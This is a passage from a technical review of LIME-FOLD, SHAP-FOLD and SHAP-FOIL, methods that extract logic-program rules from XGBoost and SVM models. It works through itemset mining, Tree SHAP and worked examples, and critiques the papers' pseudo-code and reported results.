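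Shakerin and Gupta state that LIME-FOLD runs 80 times faster than Aleph on average. The times in the table give ratios from 10 (wine) to 225 (ionosphere), with a mean of 73 and a median of 44. Aleph's total time over all ten datasets is 66 times that of LIME-FOLD.

Shakerin and Gupta don't say whether their times include training XGBoost and running LIME. The accompanying text mentions only the FOLD algorithm, which finished in under a minute. On kidney, the reported time is 0.6 seconds for 400 rows, or 1.5 milliseconds per row. LIME has to query the model many times for each row, so this figure most likely covers only the rule learner. Starting from a raw table would take longer. Aleph's times depend on a setting that let it explore up to 500,000 nodes in a search. A lower limit would presumably have made it faster but its rules somewhat worse.

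### What the filter leaves unsolved

Shakerin considers local optima a remaining weakness of FOLD, and he writes that the algorithms guided by a statistical model no longer have it. This claim seems too strong for LIME-FOLD. The filter decides which facts FOLD receives, but FOLD still adds one literal at a time, chosen by information gain.

FOLD can fail even when LIME selects the right features, as in the earlier example of a bank that approves people with exactly one of two kinds of account. For a customer who has only the first account, if each changed feature halves the weight of a perturbed copy, LIME's linear fit gives each account a coefficient of 1/3 and anything irrelevant a coefficient of 0. The same two features rank highest for every other customer, so FOLD receives two facts per customer, one about each account. But every literal still has a gain of zero, as it did for FOIL,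 and swapping the positive and negative examples doesn't change that. FOLD therefore lists the approved customers by name, although two clauses with two literals each would have described the model exactly.

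## SHAP-FOLD: rules found by mining Shapley values

LIME-FOLD fails on the example of the bank with two kinds of account because FOLD adds one literal at a time, and neither account is informative alone. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) describes SHAP-FOLD, which could avoid this by choosing all the literals of a clause together. SHAP-FOLD keeps FOLD's defaults and exceptions but replaces information gain with high-utility itemset mining, a technique for analysing sales records. It also uses the sizes of the importance scores, which LIME-FOLD discards.

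### High-utility itemset mining

Retailers search their sales records for sets of products that customers often buy together, but these sets may not earn the most. High-utility itemset mining looks for the sets that earn the most in total. In Shakerin and Gupta's example, caviar and champagne rarely sell together but may earn more than milk and bread, which often sell together.

Each purchase is a transaction, which is a set of items, and each item has a utility in each transaction, such as the profit on it. The utility of an itemset $X$ is the sum of its items' utilities over all the transactions $T$ that contain the whole set:

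$$u(X) = \sum_{T \supseteq X}\ \sum_{i \in X} u(i,T)$$

A transaction that lacks even one item of $X$ contributes nothing. Shakerin and Gupta illustrate this with five transactions:

| Transaction | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| T1 | – | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| T2 | 5 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| T3 | 10 | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| T4 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |

The set {b,c,e} occurs in T0, T1 and T4, with utilities of 14, 14 and 9, for a total of 37. Adding d excludes T4 but adds 6 in each of the other two transactions, so {b,c,d,e} has a utility of 40. This is the highest in the table, even though {b,c,e} occurs in more transactions. Adding a as well leaves only T0 and lowers the utility to 25.

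Searching by frequency is easier because adding an item never makes a set more frequent, so a miner can ignore every extension of a rare set. Fournier-Viger points out in *An Introduction to High-Utility Itemset Mining* that utility can rise, fall or stay the same when an item is added. Miners therefore rely on upper bounds. One simple bound is the total value of all the transactions that contain the set. Only T0 contains both a and b, and its items are worth 25 in total. Once a miner has found {b,c,d,e}, which scores 40, it can skip every itemset that contains both a and b.

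In the original form of the problem, the user must set a minimum utility. With a minimum of 25, the table yields eleven itemsets, but it is hard to know in advance which minimum will yield a useful number. In top-k mining, the user instead sets k, the number of itemsets to return. The miner starts with a minimum utility of zero and raises it to the lowest utility among the best k itemsets found so far. SHAP-FOLD uses k = 1, so it gets only the best itemset.

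### From itemsets to clauses

SHAP-FOLD treats each example as a transaction, each of its feature values as an item, and each Shapley value as a utility. The best itemset becomes the body of a clause. According to Shakerin, the aim is to group examples for which the same feature values are responsible for the prediction, and to cover each group with one clause.

Suppose the tiny bank from the background section has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of having or lacking a steady job and a clean record. If the model approves only those with both, each approved applicant has a Shapley value of 0.375 for the job and 0.375 for the record. The pair has a utility of $100 \times 0.75 = 75$, while the job alone has 37.5. The miner therefore returns the pair, which gives one clause with two literals.

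If the model instead approves anyone with either quality, applicants who have both get 0.125 for each, and those who have only a job get 0.375 for it. The job alone then has a utility of $12.5 + 37.5 = 50$, the record alone also has 50, and the pair has 25. SHAP-FOLD would pick one of the single items and then cover the remaining applicants with the other, which gives two clauses with one literal each. Totals over many explanations can therefore distinguish the two rules, which a single explanation can't.

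The full algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take the transactions of the positive examples that no clause covers yet, and mine the itemset with the highest utility. Its items form the default.
2. Count the false positives, which are the negative examples that the default covers.
3. If there are too many, swap the positive and negative examples, run the whole procedure on them, and attach the resulting exceptions to the default, as FOLD does.
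4. Remove the positives that the finished clause covers, and start again until none remain.

In the pseudo-code, a single false positive triggers the search for exceptions. The implementation instead accepts a clause once it reaches a set accuracy, such as 85 per cent, to avoid learning exceptions that only fit noise.

Step 1 uses only the positive examples. Information gain compares how many positives and negatives a literal keeps, but utility depends on the negatives only indirectly, through the model that the Shapley values explain. The default can therefore be very broad, and the exceptions have to correct it.

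Utility also favours longer clauses when every transaction that contains an itemset also contains another item with positive utility. Adding that item always raises the score, however little the item matters. Shakerin and Gupta put only a subset of each example's feature values into its transaction, which should limit the problem, but they don't explain how they choose the subset.

Like LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD needs numeric features divided into intervals beforehand. The mining step is a more likely reason for this than SHAP, the explanation Shakerin and Gupta give. Mining counts how often the same item recurs, and two patients rarely have exactly the same cholesterol level. SHAP can score numeric features, and the version that SHAP-FOLD uses works directly with the thresholds in a model's trees.

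### TreeExplainer

That version is TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for sums of trees such as XGBoost models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced its algorithm, Tree SHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Computing a Shapley value requires the model's expected output when only some features are known, which one can estimate by following the example down the tree. The example takes its usual branch at nodes that test known features and both branches at nodes that test unknown ones. The results from the two branches are weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

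Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Each of the four combinations is equally common, so the expected risk is 20. The tree has the same structure as the tiny bank's rule, so for a person with both symptoms, fever and cough get 30 points each. They showed the tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

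With $M$ features there are $2^M$ subsets of known features, and a direct calculation would send the example down every tree once for each subset. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the time grows as $TL2^M$. Tree SHAP goes through each tree only once, handling all subsets at the same time. At each leaf it records the share of subsets of each size that lead there, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. The values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree. The time grows as $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$ and $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a model with 1,000 such trees takes 0.08 seconds.

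SHAP-FOLD needs this speed because it requires an explanation of every row of the table. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that methods that sample a model's outputs would need almost two days of processor time to produce stable explanations for a chronic kidney disease dataset with 333 features. TreeExplainer has no sampling error, but it only works on trees and must read their thresholds, leaf values and row counts.

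### The Cars program

The UCI Cars dataset describes 1,728 cars by price, maintenance cost, number of doors, number of persons they hold, trunk size and safety, and the task is to predict which cars are acceptable. From an XGBoost model trained on it, SHAP-FOLD learned the program below, in which the numbering is new and some conditions stand in a different order:

```
(1) acceptable(X) :- safety(X,high), not ab0(X).
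    ab0(X) :- persons(X,2).
    ab0(X) :- maintenance(X,very_high).
(2) acceptable(X) :- safety(X,medium), persons(X,4), not ab1(X).
    ab1(X) :- trunk(X,small), price(X,very_high).
    ab1(X) :- maintenance(X,very_high), price(X,high).
(3) acceptable(X) :- safety(X,medium), persons(X,>5), trunk(X,big).
```

Clause 1 accepts cars with high safety unless they hold only two people or cost a great deal to maintain. The dataset contains every combination of the six features exactly once, so the number of cars a rule covers is easy to calculate. A third of the cars, 576, have high safety, and the exceptions remove half of them, leaving 288. The default is therefore very broad, and the clause relies heavily on its exceptions to separate the classes.

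Clause 2 accepts four-person cars with medium safety, except very expensive cars with a small trunk and cars with both a high price and very high maintenance costs. It accepts 164 cars. Clause 3 accepts the 64 cars with medium safety, a big trunk and room for more than five people. It has no exceptions because its default covered no negative examples. Low-safety cars are never acceptable because no clause mentions them, and the rules don't use the number of doors.

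A car with a medium price, very high maintenance costs, room for four, a medium trunk and medium safety is acceptable under these rules. Clause 1 fails because the safety is only medium, and clause 3 fails because of the seats and the trunk. Clause 2 succeeds because its two positive literals hold and so does `not ab1(X)`, since both rules for `ab1` require a price above medium.

If the same car had high safety instead, the program would classify it as unacceptable, which makes little sense. Clauses 2 and 3 would no longer apply because both require medium safety, and the maintenance costs would block clause 1. The same reversal happens for 48 combinations of the other five features. Running XGBoost on these pairs of cars would show whether the model also does this or whether SHAP-FOLD introduced it, but Shakerin and Gupta report no such check.

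### Gaps in the pseudo-code

The recursive step cannot work as printed. The pseudo-code passes all the remaining negatives and positives to the search for exceptions, not just those the default covers. If the first exception clause then covers any positive example, the next swap repeats the original call, and the program never ends. The implementation presumably passes on only the covered examples, as FOLD should. The Cars program supports this, since the exceptions to clause 1 don't mention low safety, but would have to account for low-safety cars if the search had included every unacceptable car.

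Shakerin and Gupta don't explain how a negative Shapley value becomes a utility, or whether the utilities change when the classes swap. They state that feature importance lies between 0 and 1, but in their heart-disease example one feature lowers the model's output, so its Shapley value is negative.

If the negative values are left unchanged, a miner that uses a transaction's total as an upper bound on the value of its itemsets may discard the best one. For example, if a is worth 5 and b is worth −4, the total is 1, but {a} alone is worth 5.

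Ignoring the signs causes a different problem. At the bank that approves anyone with a steady job or a clean record, the Shapley values for an applicant with a job and arrears are 0.375 for the job and −0.125 for the arrears. If both are treated as positive, the set {job, arrears} has a utility of $100 \times 0.5 = 50$, the same as the job alone. SHAP-FOLD could then learn `approve(X) :- steady_job(X), arrears(X)`, which wrongly presents arrears as a reason for approval.

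The most sensible choice would be to drop negative values when mining the positive class and to reverse all the signs after a swap, so that features that pushed the model towards "no" count in favour of an exception. The Cars program is consistent with this. Every false positive of clause 1 has high safety, so if high safety had kept a positive utility after the swap, adding it to `persons(X,2)` would have raised the total utility without losing any transactions. The actual exception leaves it out. This could also be because SHAP-FOLD removes the default's own literals before it looks for exceptions.

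SHAP-FOLD also differs from LIME-FOLD in where it gets the examples' classes. LIME-FOLD takes them from XGBoost's predictions, but SHAP-FOLD's pseudo-code takes them from the dataset's labels, while the utilities still come from the model. The labels and utilities conflict whenever the model makes a mistake. If XGBoost declines an applicant whom the dataset labels as approved, she counts as a positive example, but the Shapley values in her transaction explain why the model declined her. The resulting theory partly describes the data, which weakens the claim that it is faithful to the model.

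### Does SHAP-FOLD escape local optima?

Shakerin and Gupta say SHAP-FOLD has an advantage over FOIL because it "does not get stuck in a local optima". This is largely true of the search for a single clause, because the miner compares itemsets of every length and returns the one with the highest utility, so the result does not depend on an early choice of literal.

SHAP-FOLD can find rules for the bank that approves people with exactly one of two kinds of account, where FOLD could only list names. With 100 customers in each of the four groups, a customer who has only the first account gets a Shapley value of 0.25 for having it and 0.25 for lacking the second. The two conditions together have a utility of 50, and either alone has 25, so SHAP-FOLD learns a clause with both. It then learns a matching clause for customers who have only the second account, and the two clauses describe the model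 exactly. This works only if the black box has learned the pattern, and XGBoost may miss it because it also builds its trees one greedy split at a time.

However, SHAP-FOLD still chooses its clauses one after another and never revises an earlier one. Suppose a bank approves ten homeowners, ten civil servants and ten pensioners, with no overlap, and declines everyone else. Three clauses with one literal each would cover them. Eight people in each group also have a savings account, which none of the declined applicants have. If each of these feature values has a utility of 0.2 wherever it occurs, and the transactions contain nothing else, the utilities are:

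- savings account: $24 \times 0.2 = 4.8$
- homeowner with a savings account: $8 \times 0.4 = 3.2$
- homeowner: $10 \times 0.2 = 2$

The values for the other two groups are the same as for homeowners. SHAP-FOLD starts with the savings account clause, which covers 24 people. Two people from each group remain, so it still needs the other three clauses and ends up with four instead of three. Shakerin and Gupta illustrate the same fault in FOIL.

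The itemset with the highest utility may also not make the best clause, because the utility score ignores how many negative examples the clause covers. Even a perfect search can therefore return a default that needs many exceptions.

### Results on nine datasets

Shakerin and Gupta compared SHAP-FOLD with Aleph on nine UCI datasets, using an XGBoost model for each. Times are in seconds.

| Dataset | Rows | Aleph, F1 | SHAP-FOLD, F1 | Aleph, recall | SHAP-FOLD, recall | Aleph, time | SHAP-FOLD, time |
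|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cars | 1,728 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 73 | 5 |
| credit-a | 690 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 180 | 7 |
| breast-w | 699 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 10 | 2 |
| kidney | 400 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 | 1 |
| voting | 435 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 25 | 1 |
| autism | 704 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 476 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 351 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 113 | 2 |
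| heart | 270 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 28 | 1 |
| King-Rook v. King-Pawn | 3,196 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 836 | 8 |

SHAP-FOLD's F1 score is at least as high as Aleph's on all nine datasets, and its average is 0.90, compared with 0.82 for Aleph. About three quarters of the total improvement comes from the autism and cars datasets. The gain is at most 0.06 on each of the other seven, and the systems tie on kidney and King-Rook v. King-Pawn. Shakerin and Gupta don't state how they divided the data into training and test rows.

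Most of the gain is in recall, which improves on every dataset except King-Rook v. King-Pawn, where both systems reach 0.99. On cars, recall rises from 0.63 to 0.94, while precision rises only from 0.83 to 0.84. Precision falls slightly on kidney and ionosphere. Shakerin and Gupta attribute the better recall to negation as failure, because without it Aleph has to learn very specific clauses that miss many positives. The Cars program makes this plausible, since Aleph would need six clauses to express clause 1 without negation, one for each permitted combination of seats and maintenance cost.

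But FOLD and LIME-FOLD learn exceptions too, so this explanation doesn't show that mining Shapley values improves the rules. Shakerin and Gupta ran neither system in this experiment. A rough comparison is possible because six of the datasets also appear in the LIME-FOLD experiment, with the same F1 scores for Aleph. On these six, LIME-FOLD's F1 averages 0.89 and SHAP-FOLD's 0.90. SHAP-FOLD's largest lead is 0.03, on autism. LIME-FOLD leads only on voting, by 0.01, and that may be due to a misprint. The table gives SHAP-FOLD an F1 of 0.96 there, but its precision and recall are both 0.98, which would normally give an F1 of 0.98. The weights that LIME-FOLD discards seem to make little difference to the scores on these datasets.

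The most striking result is the difference in program length on King-Rook v. King-Pawn, a dataset of chess endgame positions on which Aleph and SHAP-FOLD have identical precision, recall, accuracy and F1. Aleph produces 283 clauses in 836 seconds, while SHAP-FOLD produces 3 clauses in 8 seconds. The count of 3 may cover only the defaults, in which case the full program is longer. The Cars program, for example, has 3 default clauses but 7 clauses when its exceptions are included.

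Shakerin and Gupta describe SHAP-FOLD as orders of magnitude faster than Aleph. Over all nine datasets, SHAP-FOLD takes 29 seconds and Aleph takes 1,746, so SHAP-FOLD is about 60 times faster. The speedup on individual datasets ranges from 5 times on breast-w and kidney to 238 times on autism. Shakerin and Gupta don't say whether SHAP-FOLD's times include training XGBoost and computing the Shapley values.

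Aleph's times are also hard to reconcile with those from the LIME-FOLD experiment. Its scores are the same on the six shared datasets, but here it runs about eight to ten times faster on four of them. On ionosphere, for example, the time falls from 1,080 seconds to 113. On autism it hardly changes, from 480 seconds to 476, so a faster computer would not easily explain the difference.

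## SHAP-FOIL: rules built around the support vectors of an SVM

SHAP-FOIL explains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose decisions depend on only some of its training examples. It starts each clause from the Shapley values of a single training example and then tests the clause on the rest of the data, whereas SHAP-FOLD builds each clause from totals over many explained rows. SHAP-FOIL uses FOIL's plain clauses, so its programs have no defaults with exceptions. In his 2019 summary, Shakerin planned to replace information gain with guidance from a model such as an SVM or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). He and Gupta published SHAP-FOIL in September 2020.

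### How an SVM decides

Suppose a bank treats each past applicant as a point whose coordinates are the applicant's feature values. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the bank approved applicant $i$ and −1 if it declined. Training an SVM means finding the boundary between the two classes that leaves the widest gap on either side, with a penalty for points that end up inside the gap or on the wrong side. To classify a new applicant $x$, the SVM computes

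$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Bigl[\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b\Bigr]$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gave to example $i$. Most of these weights are usually zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and only they affect the decision. They lie close to the boundary, and Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, describe them as the patterns "most difficult to classify".

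The kernel $K$ compares two points. A linear kernel gives a flat boundary, while other kernels allow curved ones. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x_i,x) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2)$. It equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $\gamma$.

For example, suppose an SVM with this kernel has three support vectors: Anna, Ben and Carl. Anna and Ben were approved, with weights of 1 and 2, and Carl was declined, with a weight of 3. The constant $b$ is 0.33. A new applicant has kernel values of 0.6 with Anna, 0.5 with Ben and 0.4 with Carl. The sum is $0.6 + 1.0 - 1.2 + 0.33 = 0.73$, which is positive, so the SVM approves the application.

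### Similarity to a support vector

Shakerin and Gupta define the similarity between a point $x$ and support vector $i$ as that vector's term in the sum:

$$\text{sim}_i(x) = \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

The new applicant's similarity is 0.6 to Anna, 1.0 to Ben and −1.2 to Carl, so SHAP-FOIL would group her with Ben. She is closer to Anna, but Ben has twice the weight. The idea behind the algorithm is that if certain feature values explain the decision on Ben, they also explain the decisions on the applicants most similar to him.

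This idea is plausible but not guaranteed to work. The kernel compares all the features at once, so two applicants can be very similar overall and still differ in the feature that decided Ben's case. Ben is also a borderline case, like all support vectors that the SVM classifies correctly, so the feature that decided his case may not matter much for applicants whom the SVM approves by a wide margin.

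Shakerin and Gupta justify the idea by noting that dissimilar support vectors have kernel values near zero and so hardly affect the decision. This is true of the RBF kernel, which they use on five of their eight datasets. On the other three (breast-w, kidney and heart) they use a polynomial kernel, whose formula Martens, Huysmans and colleagues give as $(1 + x_i \cdot x/c)^d$ in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008). With a single feature, $c = 1$ and $d = 2$, comparing the value 1 with itself gives 4, but comparing it with 3 gives 16, so 3 counts as more similar to 1 than 1 does. The polynomial kernel's similarity score therefore still measures a support vector's influence on the decision, but not how alike two patients are.

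### The algorithm

SHAP-FOIL needs the training data with their labels, the Shapley values, a minimum accuracy $\Theta$ for each clause, and a list of the true-positive support vectors, meaning those that are labelled positive and that the SVM also classifies as positive. It then works as follows:

1. Assign each remaining example to the support vector on the list to which it is most similar.
2. Choose the support vector with the most examples.
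3. Start from `target(X) :- true` and add that support vector's feature values as literals, in order of the size of their Shapley values, until the clause reaches the accuracy $\Theta$. For a numeric feature, the literal is an interval from the smallest to the largest value among the examples assigned to the support vector.
4. If the clause reaches $\Theta$, add it to the theory and remove the examples that it covers. Otherwise discard it.
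5. Remove the support vector from the list in either case, and return to step 1 until the list is empty.

SHAP-FOIL creates its intervals in step 3, so numeric columns don't have to be divided beforehand, as they do for LIME-FOLD and SHAP-FOLD. However, a single unusual example can widen an interval. If nine of the applicants assigned to Ben earn between $30,000 and $40,000 and the tenth earns $90,000, the clause will accept incomes from $30,000 to $90,000. Categorical features don't have this problem because the literal requires the support vector's exact value.

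FOIL continues until it has covered every positive example, whereas SHAP-FOIL stops when it runs out of support vectors. Because the number of support vectors is finite, SHAP-FOIL always terminates, but it may leave some positive examples uncovered.

The pseudo-code also has a gap in step 1. It assigns all remaining training examples, including the negative ones, although the list contains only positive support vectors. Read literally, it would let declined applicants help choose the support vector and widen the intervals for approval. The implementation presumably assigns only the positive examples. A two-dimensional example in the paper supports this, since Shakerin and Gupta attribute the number of clauses for the red class to the number of support vectors that the red points are most similar to.

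Shakerin and Gupta also don't say whether SHAP-FOIL leaves out features with negative Shapley values. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least two of three things: a steady job, a clean record and savings. If all eight combinations are equally common, a linear SVM can learn this rule exactly, and the approved applicants with exactly two of the three are support vectors. For one with a job and a clean record but no savings, the Shapley values are 1, 1 and −1. These are equal in size, so unless SHAP-FOIL leaves out negative values, it could add `not savings(X)` to the clause as readily as the other two conditions. Applicants with all three would then match no clause, even though the SVM approves them by the widest margin.

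### Splitting a region that is too coarse

The two-dimensional example with red and blue points is the dataset on which a greedy search needs four clauses instead of three. The SVM trained on it has six support vectors, and each red point is most similar to one of three. SHAP-FOIL therefore learns three clauses, one for each group of red points:

```
red(X) :- f1(X,F1), 12.02 =< F1, F1 =< 17.97,
          f2(X,F2), 12.25 =< F2, F2 =< 16.1.
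red(X) :- f1(X,F1), 5.82 =< F1, F1 =< 8.22,
          f2(X,F2), 4.8 =< F2, F2 =< 6.45.
red(X) :- f1(X,F1), 23.62 =< F1, F1 =< 26.72,
          f2(X,F2), 4.6 =< F2, F2 =< 6.85.
```

Each clause describes a rectangle, so this works well when the positive examples form compact groups. In another example from the paper, the points form a shape that a rectangle fits less well. Most of them are most similar to support vector 3, and both features matter for the decision. The rectangle around these points also contains many negative examples, so the clause falls short of $\Theta$. SHAP-FOIL discards the clause and removes support vector 3 from the list.

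The points that belonged to support vector 3 now go to the remaining support vectors. Support vector 8 has the most points in the second round, and support vector 2 gets the rest in the third. Each produces an accurate clause, so two smaller rectangles replace the one that was too coarse.

If the positive examples form an L shape, for example, a rectangle around the whole L includes the empty corner, where there may be negative examples, whereas two rectangles can follow the two arms. But SHAP-FOIL can split a region only if other support vectors remain nearby, and the split has to follow them. If an L-shaped group has only one support vector, SHAP-FOIL discards the clause and has no good replacement for it.

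### Local optima and the cost of SHAP

SHAP-FOIL can also handle the example of the bank that approves people with exactly one of two kinds of account, provided that the SVM has learned the pattern, which an RBF kernel allows. For a support vector with only the first account, having that account and lacking the second have equal Shapley values. SHAP-FOIL adds literals in order of Shapley value, so it adds one of these two even though it has no information gain, and adding the other then makes the clause exact. A second support vector gives the clause for people who have only the second account.

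Shakerin and Gupta claim that SHAP-FOIL does not suffer from local optima because an SVM is a globally optimal model. SVM training does reach a global optimum for a given kernel and penalty, unlike neural network training, but that optimum applies to the decision boundary, not the rules. Like SHAP-FOLD, SHAP-FOIL never revises a clause after accepting it, so accepting clauses in a different order could produce a shorter program.

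SHAP-FOIL should need fewer explanations than SHAP-FOLD because it uses only the Shapley values of support vectors, although its pseudo-code computes them for every row. But each explanation is harder to compute, because TreeExplainer works only on trees and general-purpose SHAP methods only approximate the values for an SVM. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel* presents an exact method, but for the Tanimoto kernel, which chemists use to compare molecules. Shakerin and Gupta don't say which SHAP method they used or how long it took. They also report no running times for SHAP-FOIL, so it is unclear whether it is as fast as the two earlier systems.

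### The heart-disease program

From UCI's heart data and an SVM with a polynomial kernel, SHAP-FOIL learned the six clauses below, in which the conditions stand in a different order from the original:

```
(1) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), thallium_test(X,7),
                        exercise_induced_angina(X).
(2) heart_disease(X) :- not major_vessels(X,0),
                        oldpeak(X,D), 1 =< D, D =< 4,
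                        maximum_heart_rate_achieved(X,R),
                        106 =< R, R =< 154.
(3) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), thallium_test(X,7),
                        not major_vessels(X,0).
(4) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), thallium_test(X,7),
                        age(X,A), 35 =< A, A =< 52.
(5) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), exercise_induced_angina(X),
                        maximum_heart_rate_achieved(X,R),
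                        120 =< R, R =< 147.
(6) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), male(X),
                        not major_vessels(X,0).
```

Type 4 chest pain means "asymptomatic" and a thallium result of 7 means a reversible defect. The feature `oldpeak` measures how far the ST segment of the heart's electrical trace drops during exercise compared with rest.

An example patient is a 58-year-old man with asymptomatic chest pain, a normal thallium test and three coloured vessels. During exercise his heart rate reaches 150, he has no angina and his ST segment drops by 0.5. Clauses 1, 3 and 4 fail because the thallium test is normal. Clause 2 fails because the drop is less than 1, and clause 5 fails because he has no angina. Clause 6 succeeds because he is a man with asymptomatic chest pain and the number of coloured vessels isn't 0, so the program predicts heart disease. No clause would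 succeed for a woman with the same results.

LIME-FOLD's program gives the opposite answer for this man if his blood pressure is 130 and his cholesterol 210, because the only clause that could apply to him has an exception for patients with three coloured vessels. The two programs explain different black boxes, XGBoost and an SVM, so each could be faithful to its own model. But Shakerin and Gupta take a higher vessel count to mean less narrowing in the LIME-FOLD paper, while here they read `not major_vessels(X,0)` as a sign of blockage. These readings conflict, so at least one must be wrong, and a doctor would have to know which before using either program.

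Together, clauses 1, 3 and 4 classify patients with a reversible defect and asymptomatic chest pain as ill if they also have exercise angina, at least one coloured vessel, or an age between 35 and 52. The age condition is odd because a patient of 50 counts as ill while one of 60 with otherwise identical results may not, even though heart disease generally becomes more common with age. The interval may reflect the ages of the patients assigned to that support vector. Age may have counted against disease there, and SHAP-FOIL may have added it anyway because its Shapley value was large in magnitude.

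The upper limits in the other intervals cause similar problems. Clause 2 covers an ST drop of 4 but not 5, although a larger drop would normally be more worrying. Each interval only records the range of values in a group of training examples, so reading it as a medical threshold would be misleading.

Negation as failure can also cause errors when data are missing. The program can't prove `major_vessels(X,0)` for a man who has never had a fluoroscopy, so `not major_vessels(X,0)` holds for him. If he has asymptomatic chest pain, clause 6 predicts heart disease as if the test had found something. LIME-FOLD's explicitly negated facts avoid this error. Shakerin and Gupta use negation here only as shorthand for yes-or-no features whose value is "no". They suggest that similarity to negative support vectors could later supply real exceptions, since the score for those vectors is negative and so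 measures dissimilarity.

### Results on eight datasets

Shakerin and Gupta compared SHAP-FOIL with Aleph and with the SVMs it explains. The table gives the F1 scores of all three and the number of lines in the logic programs that SHAP-FOIL and Aleph produced. For sonar, Shakerin and Gupta report a program length but no scores.

| Dataset | Kernel | SVM, F1 | Aleph, F1 | SHAP-FOIL, F1 | Aleph, lines | SHAP-FOIL, lines |
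|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-j | RBF | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 30 | 22 |
| breast-w | polynomial | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 20 | 5 |
| ecoli | RBF | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 13 | 8 |
| kidney | polynomial | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 10 | 5 |
| voting | RBF | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 7 | 5 |
| autism | RBF | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 11 | 6 |
| ionosphere | RBF | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 13 | 14 |
| heart | polynomial | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 13 | 6 |
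| sonar | – | – | – | – | 10 | 6 |

The average F1 score is 0.93 for the SVMs, 0.81 for Aleph and 0.90 for SHAP-FOIL. SHAP-FOIL scores higher than Aleph on every dataset except voting, but about half of its total lead comes from the autism dataset. Compared with Aleph, it improves average recall (from 0.78 to 0.89) more than average precision (from 0.86 to 0.91).

Shakerin and Gupta attribute SHAP-FOIL's lower score than Aleph on the voting dataset to the SVM, which also scores below Aleph there. This makes sense if the quality of the model limits the quality of the rules, but the limit can't be strict, since SHAP-FOIL scores above its own SVM on the heart dataset.

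SHAP-FOIL's largest loss relative to the SVM is on the autism dataset, where the SVM makes almost no errors and SHAP-FOIL scores 0.88. The cause isn't clear from the scores, but some patterns that suit an SVM are hard to express in clauses. An SVM can represent "at least seven of these ten conditions hold" with one weighted sum, while plain clauses need one clause for each choice of seven conditions, or 120 in total. Martens and colleagues describe a more compact form, the M-of-N rule, which states how many conditions must hold, but SHAP-FOIL's clauses don't take this form.

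All eight datasets also appear in the LIME-FOLD experiment, with the same F1 scores for Aleph. On these datasets, LIME-FOLD has an average F1 of 0.89 and SHAP-FOIL 0.90. The two systems differ most on heart, where SHAP-FOIL leads by 0.10, and credit-j, where LIME-FOLD leads by 0.08. The comparison is rough because the black boxes differ and Shakerin and Gupta don't state how they split the data into training and test rows for SHAP-FOIL.

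The claims about program length are stronger than the figures support. Shakerin and Gupta write that SHAP-FOIL often produces "an order of magnitude fewer rules" than Aleph. The largest reduction in the table is a factor of four, on breast-w, and the median is 1.7. On ionosphere, SHAP-FOIL's program is one line longer than Aleph's. Across all nine datasets, Aleph's programs total 127 lines and SHAP-FOIL's total 77.

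The reported length of Aleph's program for the heart data also varies, from 13 lines in the table to 15 clauses in the text and 18 clauses in the LIME-FOLD paper. SHAP-FOIL's program has six clauses, so Aleph's is about two to three times as long, depending on which figure is used.

### Earlier ways to extract rules from SVMs

Shakerin and Gupta object that earlier methods for SVMs treat the model as a black box, work only with certain kernels, or produce rules that are too complex. Their example of excessive complexity is SVM+Prototypes, by Núñez and colleagues. It clusters the training points in each class, starting with one cluster per class. It then draws a box or an ellipsoid for each cluster, using the cluster's centre and the support vector farthest from it. If a box extends into the other class, for example because one of its corners falls there, the method forms more clusters and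 tries again. Each final box becomes a rule.

Núñez and colleagues tested the method on the iris data, in which each flower has four measurements. Over 30 random splits into training and test data, the SVM had an average error of 3 per cent and the box rules 4.7 per cent, so the rules lost little accuracy. But a box has limits in every dimension, and the rule for one of the species restricts all four measurements:

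```
versicolour(X) :- sepal_length(X,A), 4.42 =< A, A =< 7.13,
                  sepal_width(X,B),  2.04 =< B, B =< 3.50,
                  petal_length(X,C), 2.89 =< C, C =< 5.17,
                  petal_width(X,D),  0.90 =< D, D =< 1.79.
```

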